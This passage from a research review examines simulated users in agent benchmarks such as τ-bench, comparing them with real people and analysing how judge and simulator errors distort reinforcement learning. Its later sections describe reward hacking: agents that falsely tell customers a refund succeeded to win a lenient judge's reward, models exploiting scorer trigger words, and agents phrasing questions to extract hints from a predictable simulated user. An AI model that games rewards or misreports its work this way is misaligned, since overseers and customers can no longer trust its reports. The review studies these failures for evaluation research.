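### Abandoned goals and early disclosure

Jain and Sandhu counted 134 cases in which the simulated user abandoned its goal. For each user model and domain with enough examples, they compared the agent's pass rate with and without this breach. The pass rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower with the breach. This drop would be expected if users accept the wrong outcome, as Ivan would if he took the wrong refund, because the final database then differs from the required one.

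Early disclosure was much more common, with 480 cases, but the average pass rate was only 0.043 lower, and in more than half of the comparisons it was higher. One telecom user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent hadn't asked for either, but learning them early doesn't change the correct final state of the phone or database, so the state check can't detect the breach.

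In successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, and the direction was the same for all seven simulated users. Jain and Sandhu attribute this to the disclosure. That is plausible, since an agent doesn't need to look for a fault that the customer has already described, but they didn't control which conversations included early disclosure. Users may reveal more in tasks that need fewer steps anyway.

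*EAU* (2026), a system for training agents that deal with users, also lists leaking hidden information as one of the faults of simulated users. For part of the training, it replaces the language model that plays the user with a simulated user that follows explicit rules about what to reveal and when.

A simulated user can also break its instructions by claiming an action it never took. In one telecom conversation, Gemma-26B wrote "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" but didn't call the tool, and later checks showed the phone still in aeroplane mode. The agent still got full reward, perhaps because a later step corrected the phone. In another conversation, the same model reported that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed. These cases contradict Sierra's account, because tools give the user accurate information only if it calls them and reports what they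 return.

Following the disclosure rule and following the other instructions seem to be separate abilities. Scores on the two sets of criteria were almost uncorrelated across the seven simulated users (ρ = 0.071). Excluding the disclosure criteria moved Qwen3.6-35B from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B from fourth to last. Price isn't a good guide to fidelity, since Gemma-31B had higher fidelity than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about a tenth of the cost.

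### How far the fidelity results reach

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so it could overlook the same things both times. One of the two researchers checked ten tasks in full and another 50 criteria and judgments by hand. A separate check, which used no language model, compared the telecom users' tool calls with the required ones. In 54 of 658 conversations, the user never made a required change to the phone, and 23 of these conversations had passed every criterion. Some of the missing changes may be the agent's fault, because the user should act only when asked. But in 20 conversations, Claude had passed the user on a criterion directly about the missing action.

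Jain and Sandhu used one agent and one rollout per task, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. They showed that early disclosure is associated with shorter successful rollouts, which reinforcement learning would reward in full. But they didn't train any agents, so they didn't show that an agent trained on these rollouts would ask too few questions.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did train agents with different users, but these users gave too little information rather than too much. They masked each sentence of the user's replies as inaudible with a probability of up to 40%, without showing the user which ones. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained without masking solved 53.9% of τ²-bench's retail tasks without masking and 41.2% with 40% masking. An agent trained with 40% masking solved 39.2% at that same level, so training with masking hadn't helped.

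Masked users became more useful when Bao and colleagues changed GRPO to compare points in different attempts where the agent had the same information. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 76.8% of tasks with masked users, compared with 72.0% under ordinary GRPO. The ordinary GRPO results are some evidence that an agent trained with overly informative users can handle less informative ones about as well as an agent trained with less informative users. But masking removes information from the conversation, while early disclosure only changes when it arrives, so the two could affect an agent's learning differently.

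## How simulated users differ from real people

A simulated user can follow its private instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Jain and Sandhu measured only how well it follows the instructions. In one τ-bench retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if the customer has it, the order number. A person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later, when the agent asked which order it was, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and explained in the same message that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

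Both conversations come from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, for which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all of τ-bench with people in place of the simulated user.

### People in place of the simulator

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each participant read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat with the agent (GPT-5.2), ended the conversation when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

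Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for effort and invented facts. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening probably removed some of the messiest conversations, so the real gap between people and simulators may be wider than the measured one.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators' behaviour. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

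| Share of the user's turns | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain a polite word, such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulators also tend to give details sooner. In a comparison on 50 tasks, people used 32% of their words in their first two turns, while GPT-5-mini used 43%. People also complained more bluntly, with phrases such as "This is ridiculous", where simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

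In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. The person playing the customer gave a reservation number that turned out to belong to another trip, then gave a second number, and then refused the agent's proposed changes with "No" and "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, also had trouble with the booking, but it apologised, asked the agent to help find the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle–Dallas booking the agent had just looked up. GPT-4o gave the agent much more to act on, although the bags may have been added to the wrong trip.

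The counts of complaints and changes of approach cover all the user's turns, so they don't show how people react to a particular mistake. The comparison also leaves out real customers who decide they no longer want the refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user stops only when it has reached its goal. Zhou and colleagues' participants were instructed to pursue the same goals, so they weren't free to give up on them either.

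### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and has six equally weighted parts. Four describe the user's behaviour: communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reaction to errors. For each behaviour, such as polite turns, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

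The figures in the table give GPT-4o a score of about 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. Each part is the average of several such scores.

The fifth part concerns success rates. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compare the agent's success with the simulator and with people at each level:

outcome error = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |success with simulator − success with people|

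The sixth part measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The index is then

(style + information + clarification + reaction + survey + 100 × (1 − outcome error)) / 6

The table shows the results for eight of the 31 simulators. The first row compares groups of people with each other.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Survey | Outcome error | Index |
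|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
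| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. Most simulators scored lowest on style, where none scored above 60.8. More capable models don't always simulate customers more realistically. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

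A high index doesn't guarantee accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest scores, but its outcome error is the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has one of the highest scores, but its outcome error is twice as large. Four of the index's six parts measure behaviour, and some of the behaviours, such as using dashes, probably have little effect on whether the agent completes the task. A developer who mainly needs realistic success rates should therefore check the outcome error separately.

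### Simulators are not always easier

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller average gap that varied with task difficulty. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each did four tasks with the same agent.

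The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, compared with 50.0% with the simulated user. But simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks. On the three tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

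The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks may explain part of the first result. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent probably failed some of the tasks in the 0% group by chance, and would have done better on them in a second simulation too. Chance selection is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so it should have scored slightly above 60% in a second simulation of those tasks, although three tasks is a very small sample.

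Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with the simulator. Many failures with people therefore arose because a participant misunderstood something or only partly followed the instructions.

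This complicates the idea of an "easy mode". Real customers also make some of the participants' mistakes, such as misreading the agent's question, and an agent should learn to handle them. Other mistakes come from acting out a script. If a participant forgets that the customer also wanted to exchange a garden hose, the state check fails, but a real customer who doesn't request an exchange presumably doesn't want one. Zhou and colleagues' participants also followed scripts, so failures of this kind, and not only the simulators' cooperativeness, probably contribute to the gap between 63.6% and 77.8%.

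### Dialect, age and country

Half of the US groups in Seshadri and colleagues' study were White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and the other half were Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The outcome error here uses six difficulty levels and is in percentage points.

| US participants | Agent's success (%) | Outcome error |
|---|---|---|
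| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

The average success rate with simulated users, 50.0%, is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English, and the difference between the two groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The figure for older AAVE speakers is less certain because the group had only 22 participants.

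The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 25.2% for the other group. The reason is unclear, but simple differences in style don't explain it, since the two groups wrote messages of similar length and used polite words about equally often. Dialect and race coincided in the study, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, 2026) offers a possible reason why simulation fits some people better, which is that language models imitate only a narrow range of human dialogue and do best with people whose writing resembles the models' own.

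Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, and none of the differences between countries was statistically significant. For these groups, simulation overestimated the agent's success on the easiest tasks, perhaps again partly because of how the tasks were selected.

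### When people and the state check disagree

Zhou and colleagues also used their survey to test the reward itself, including in environments whose tools are code. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a reward of 1. Since 63.6% of conversations earned a reward of 1, these mismatches amount to about 127 and 104 conversations, respectively. People were at least as likely to report success when the reward was 0 as when it was 1, and they rated efficiency, smoothness and other qualities nearly the same in both groups.

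Zhou and colleagues didn't sort these disagreements by cause, but other audits show that some of the zero rewards come from faulty answer keys. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but received a reward of 0 because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also checks τ-bench's airline tasks for answer keys that contradict the company's policy or the database.

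In other tasks, the policy allows more than one answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found seven such tasks among τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. For instance, the airline's policy mentions compensation after "changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents usually took this to mean that a customer who changes nothing gets no compensation, but the answer key expects agents to pay it. Three agents attempted one of these tasks four times each and never succeeded. Cao also found two ambiguities in the retail policy, but they affect no tasks because the tools' code prevents agents from acting on them.

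The next version, τ³-bench, changed the users' instructions or the answer keys in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the policy as it was. One rule is unclear about whether a customer with a basic economy ticket may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. τ³-bench now allows this in one task and refuses it in another.

Seven tasks would account for only 21 of Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations, and 29 tasks for 87, so even if all of those had been unfair failures, they couldn't explain all 127 cases. The original τ-bench tasks they used had further faults, but some of the zero rewards were probably deserved. A customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, or may not notice that it went to the wrong card.

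Correct refusals explain some of the disagreement in the other direction. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. The survey had a separate answer for tasks that failed for a policy reason the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer earned a reward of 1. Both verdicts are right in these cases, because the customer didn't get what they wanted but the agent did its job. If the 33% includes these refusals, the state check's true error rate is lower.

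However, an agent can also earn full reward on such tasks without explaining anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, or about 26 of the 165 tasks in total.

Role-playing makes the human verdicts less reliable too. Participants had no money at stake and couldn't check later whether a refund arrived. Someone who overlooked part of the instructions could sincerely report success while the database lacked a required change. The survey therefore doesn't show that the state check is wrong half the time, but it does show that passing the check isn't the same as satisfying the customer. An agent trained only on the check has no direct incentive to satisfy the customer.

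Replacing the check with a simulated user's opinion would introduce other errors. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also reported more willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as complete.

### Models trained to act as users

Most simulated users are models trained as assistants, which may be why they are so helpful and polite. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the human side of conversations. They trained it on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, each paired with a short summary of what the user wanted. It learned to write the first message, react to the assistant's replies and end the conversation.

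In Naous and colleagues' own tests, UserLM-8b resembled real users much more closely than GPT-4o did. Its opening messages were about as varied as those of real users, and it was far better at ending conversations at the right point. When the assistant suggested something else, it stuck to its purpose in 94.7% of cases, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o. A GPT-4o assistant's score on maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8b also added many more demands of its own, such as a particular function name, so the tasks may have become harder as well as more lifelike.

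*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match both the wording of people's responses and the beliefs, goals, emotions and attitudes behind them. The data include news comments, book reviews, emails and Reddit discussions. The model scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative on how well its responses matched real ones. In a study with 111 participants, 55.9% rated the model's response to a Reddit post as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the next best model.

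UserLM-8b and HumanLM-opinion both did poorly on τ-bench. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, the lowest of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8b used 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

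Their training makes this explanation plausible. UserLM-8b learned to fill in the details of a vague purpose, while a τ-bench user must follow exact details and conditions. If the simulated user adds a demand, the state check can fail. HumanLM-opinion appears to be the version trained on Reddit discussions of personal problems, such as family conflicts. These discussions don't require people to give order numbers or confirm refunds.

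These results leave open whether training on human conversations could work for customer service. None of the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested was trained on τ-bench conversations with people, and the researchers kept the conversations they collected out of training so that they could use them for testing. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations about shopping for clothes, found that simulators based on human data were more realistic than one that relied on a prompt. The advantage was clearest when the simulators talked to an unfamiliar kind of assistant, but all of them still differed significantly from people.

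### Better prompts and user profiles

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can improve one behaviour and worsen another. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The table shows the results on 50 tasks.

| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
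|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite word (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two turns (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Turns that express uncertainty (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Turns that show emotion (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns with a dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Outcome error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and revealed information more slowly, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed even less emotion than before. More than half of the fall in the index comes from the score for reactions to errors, which depends on rare words and may vary considerably between runs. The rise in outcome error is more worrying because it means the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

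Seshadri and colleagues also found mixed results. Limiting the simulated user's politeness reduced the outcome error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

Detailed profiles of individual people have worked better. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on a maths problem or a document. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a profile of the user, including what they knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A simulator then used the profile to play that person.

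In maths tutoring, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, while the simulator's averaged 23.5 with a profile and 89.5 without one. Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations by assistant and by maths difficulty or document type, then compared the ratings from simulated conversations with people's ratings. Profiles raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a human one cost $5 to $6.50.

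This is the most favourable evidence for simulated users, but it comes from easier conditions. Each profile came from the conversation the simulator then had to imitate, and developers rarely have such a record for a new task. The assistants had no database to change and no company policy to follow. A high correlation shows that the simulator ranks assistants much as people do, but the correlation would be the same if the simulator rated every assistant two points too high.

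## How simulator errors change what reinforcement learning teaches

If a simulator overrates every attempt at a task by the same amount, the error doesn't affect GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts their average reward before comparing the attempts. Errors do harm when they raise the reward for one behaviour more than for another. The agent then learns the favoured behaviour, even if it would fail outside the simulator.

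### Three routes to a bad lesson

The simplest way for an error to affect training is through a wrong score for a correct record of events. For example, an agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the transcript shows this, and the judge still passes the rollout. Code can also score a correct record wrongly, as when τ²-bench's answer key required a total that included cancelled flights.

A judge can also correctly score events that could not happen in the real system. Suppose a simulated tool lets the agent exchange a keyboard and then a thermostat in separate calls, which τ-bench's code doesn't allow. The record shows two completed exchanges, so a judge that passes the rollout has read it correctly. Suppose also that exchanging both items in one call succeeds 80% of the time in either environment, while exchanging them separately succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and never in the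 real system. Training in the simulator will then favour separate exchanges.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem. Let V(π) be the average reward of a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, in the real environment, and let V_sim(π) be its average reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

V(π) > V(π′) but V_sim(π′) > V_sim(π)

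In the example, π combines the exchanges and π′ makes them separately. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, such a pair exists in any simulator that ranks policies differently from the real environment, unless the simulator or the real environment gives every policy the same reward. The proof assumes the agent sees the whole state, and it doesn't show whether training will find the pair or how much the agent would lose. The paper also shows that the problem stays within a chosen tolerance if the horizon is short enough, so longer tasks leave more room for exploitation.

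Third, a simulator can score the agent correctly but make the task easier than the developers intended. If a simulated customer volunteers the order number and the reason for the return, the agent doesn't practise asking for them. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when a leading commercial model played the user, compared with 63.6% with real people. Part of that gap may come from a better agent, because Zhou and colleagues also found 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2, and *MIMESIS* may have reused their figure. A simulated user can also make a task harder. When small Qwen models without special training played the user, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate fell to about 48%.

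### From true success to observed success

A short formula covers the first two routes. Let p be the share of an agent's rollouts that would succeed in the real system. Let a be the rate of false passes, meaning the share of failures that earn a reward of 1, and b the rate of false failures, meaning the share of successes that earn 0. A false pass may come from the judge or from a simulated tool that reported something impossible. The observed success rate is then

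(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every habit, the better habit still scores higher as long as 1 − a − b is positive. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, a habit that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.56, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.39. The difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17, which slightly weakens the training signal.

The result changes if the agent can cause the errors. Suppose the second habit is to claim success confidently, and the judge marks half of its failures as successes.

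| Habit | True success p | False passes a | False failures b | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Confident claims, strict judge | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Confident claims, lenient judge | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Training now favours confident claims, the worse habit. If the agent starts with an equal mix of honest reports and confident claims, its average reward with the lenient judge is 0.61. As it shifts to making only confident claims, the reward rises to 0.66 while true success falls from 50% to 40%. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. In this example, confident claims earn more reward than honest reports once the judge accepts more than a third of the failed attempts that the agent claims as successes.

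### Random errors and errors the agent can trigger

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of an incorrect one by

(1 − a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If half of the rollouts succeed and there are no errors, the gap is 2. With a and b both at 0.2, it falls to 1.2. At 1 − a − b = 0 the agent drifts without learning, and below zero it learns to fail. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point by deliberately corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python.

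Their theory also predicts that a positive factor only slows learning and doesn't change where it ends. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups did little damage, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A simulated tool whose responses vary between attempts is likely to cause errors in individual rewards.

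Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on errors that an agent can trigger, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with an exact program as the scorer, and then built specific faults into the scorer. One version passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python". Accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct scorer, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

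The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" was a polite opening, and the model usually still did the calculation. "Python" led it to write something resembling a program and then invent the output. To predict such effects, Egashira and colleagues compare answers containing the trigger with the rest of their group under the correct reward. Common triggers tend to cause collapse when they accompany worse answers, and to stop progress early when they accompany better ones. By this reasoning, a judge that over-rewards long, careful summaries would do less damage than one that accepts invented confirmation numbers.

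The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tested a scorer that accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, then restricted it to accept only those that erred in one direction. The restricted scorer made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Gupta and Joshi report that models did not exploit a trigger at all when it worked only half the time.

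Models can often learn to avoid false failures. When the scorer rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Models can't do this if the scorer rejects everything the agent could do, as with blocked tasks.

### When every rollout passes

Suppose three of eight rollouts of a task truly succeed. With correct rewards, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure has one of −0.77. If the scorer passes all eight, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the three good attempts.

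Training can do more harm in the stage before that. For example, a refund might fail in all eight rollouts. In seven of them, the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the judge accepts the claim and gives a reward of 1. In the eighth, the agent admits the failure and gets 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each false claim has an advantage of +0.38 and the honest report has −2.65. Once training has removed the honest reports, all eight rollouts get the same reward, which gives the agent no signal to start reporting failures again.

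Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of saturation with the scorer that accepted approximate answers. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers passed, and training stalled.

Tasks that are too easy also waste rollouts, even if every score is correct, because the agent learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds. If an agent succeeds 63.6% of the time on every task, about 3% of groups of eight will be all successes (0.636⁸). At 84%, about 25% will be. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so both shares would be higher in practice, but a cooperative simulated user still leaves the agent with fewer groups to learn from.

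### Leniency in tools, users and judges

False passes usually come from leniency, a tendency to accept actions or results that the real system or a real user would reject. Leniency works differently in each part of the environment.

A lenient tool may invent a record to fit a wrong identifier. Li and colleagues show that when an agent in Simia looked up the customer nina_cho_7712, the simulator, o4-mini, built a complete profile around that identifier. If the agent had swapped two digits, a real database would have returned "not found", but o4-mini might have built an equally convincing profile. An agent that guesses identifiers would then do as well as one that asks for them, and would probably finish sooner. This effect on the agent is an inference, since the example shows only how the simulator fills in missing data.

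A lenient simulated user accepts a result that doesn't meet its instructions. If the simulated customer Ivan Hernandez agrees to a refund to his credit card when his instructions call for a gift card, a state check still gives the agent a reward of 0, which makes it risky for the agent to offer customers alternatives. A judge that reads only the conversation would treat his agreement as evidence of success, so training would reward the agent for persuading customers to accept results that don't meet their instructions.

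A lenient judge accepts the agent's summary even when it is false. For example, the agent may write that it has refunded $54.04 when it never called the refund tool, or when the call returned an error. Zeng and colleagues chose a state check for LOGIGEN partly because agents may learn to produce convincing conversations without making the right change to the database.

Gupta and Joshi report that most language-model judges lean towards accepting answers. On a set of maths problems, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, so 1 − a − b was about 0.50. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones, which gives about 0.90. Judges can also become more lenient as the agent improves. A judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, perhaps because the stronger model's mistakes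 look more plausible.

Trained models exploit lenient judges. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge tended to accept. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. This evidence is direct, but it comes from maths problems with short answers. Judges of tool-using agents have more to check, including the tools' responses, unless a simulator made those up too.

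### One model as simulator and judge

In Simia, o4-mini is both the simulator and the judge. If it misapplies a refund rule when it writes a response, it may make the same mistake when it scores the rollout.

Suppose the simulator wrongly confirms a forbidden refund in 10% of rollouts. If an independent judge catches 70% of these errors, 3% of rollouts still pass falsely. If the judge is the same model as the simulator and catches only 10% of the errors, 9% of rollouts pass falsely. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but three times as many forbidden refunds earn a reward in the second.

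Liu and colleagues call this the circular validation problem: one language model's output is checked against another's, and neither is compared with what the real system does. Their tests suggest that using a different model doesn't fully solve the problem. In the wildlife test, models from three companies invented the same reason for rejecting a valid call. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. If each pair of judges is equally correlated, the usual formula for correlated votes, 9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, implies a correlation ρ of about 0.44.

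*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the problem can grow during training. A judge passes its blind spots on to the agent through the reward. If developers then update the judge using the agent's outputs, both models can end up sharing blind spots instead of losing them. EnvACE has a related risk because a single model plays both the agent and its tools.

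The same model can still catch some of its simulation errors when it judges the finished rollout. It can notice that a refund in one response is missing from a later one, which it couldn't have known when it wrote the first. But it has no new information about the real shop. How often a model misses its own simulation errors during training can only be inferred from tests of models as judges and predictors, which didn't involve training an agent in such a system.

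### Training against a predictable user

Zeng and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to exploit a simulated user even when its tools and rewards are code. They trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in LOGIGEN's database environments, without first training them to imitate examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent, which makes its replies nearly the same each time, and 1.0 for the other, which makes them vary. They then tested both agents on τ²-bench with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user.

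| | Trained with a predictable user (0.1) | Trained with a varied user (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stayed high | No decline |
| Tested with GPT-4.1 | Rose, then fell; in retail, the peak came around steps 600 to 700, followed by a sharp decline | Stable or improving, and eventually better than the other agent |

The decline appeared only with GPT-4.1. The first agent's skill had come to depend on how DeepSeek-V3.2 replied, since an agent that had become worse at using the tools would have done worse with both users. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a model exploits a trigger only if it works reliably, because a phrase that draws a hint from a predictable user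 may fail half the time with one whose replies vary.

The experiment is direct evidence that a predictable simulated user can produce gains that don't carry over. It is weaker evidence of how this happens, because it didn't isolate the phrases that drew hints. The agent may simply have practised with too narrow a range of replies and been confused by unfamiliar ones. The experiment used one agent for each temperature, so some of the difference could be chance. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user itself.

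The finding also affects LOGIGEN's main result. Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user both to train and to test the agent that solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks. They used the safer temperature of 1.0 in training, but the problem here did not show up in tests that used the same simulated user as training.

### Gains that disappear with real people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested trained assistants with people. Each assistant started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, and only the simulated user it trained with differed. One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to play a user, and another was that same model after training on the human side of real conversations. Two language-model judges scored each conversation, and GRPO used the scores to train the assistant.

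The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100 when the assistants met different users.

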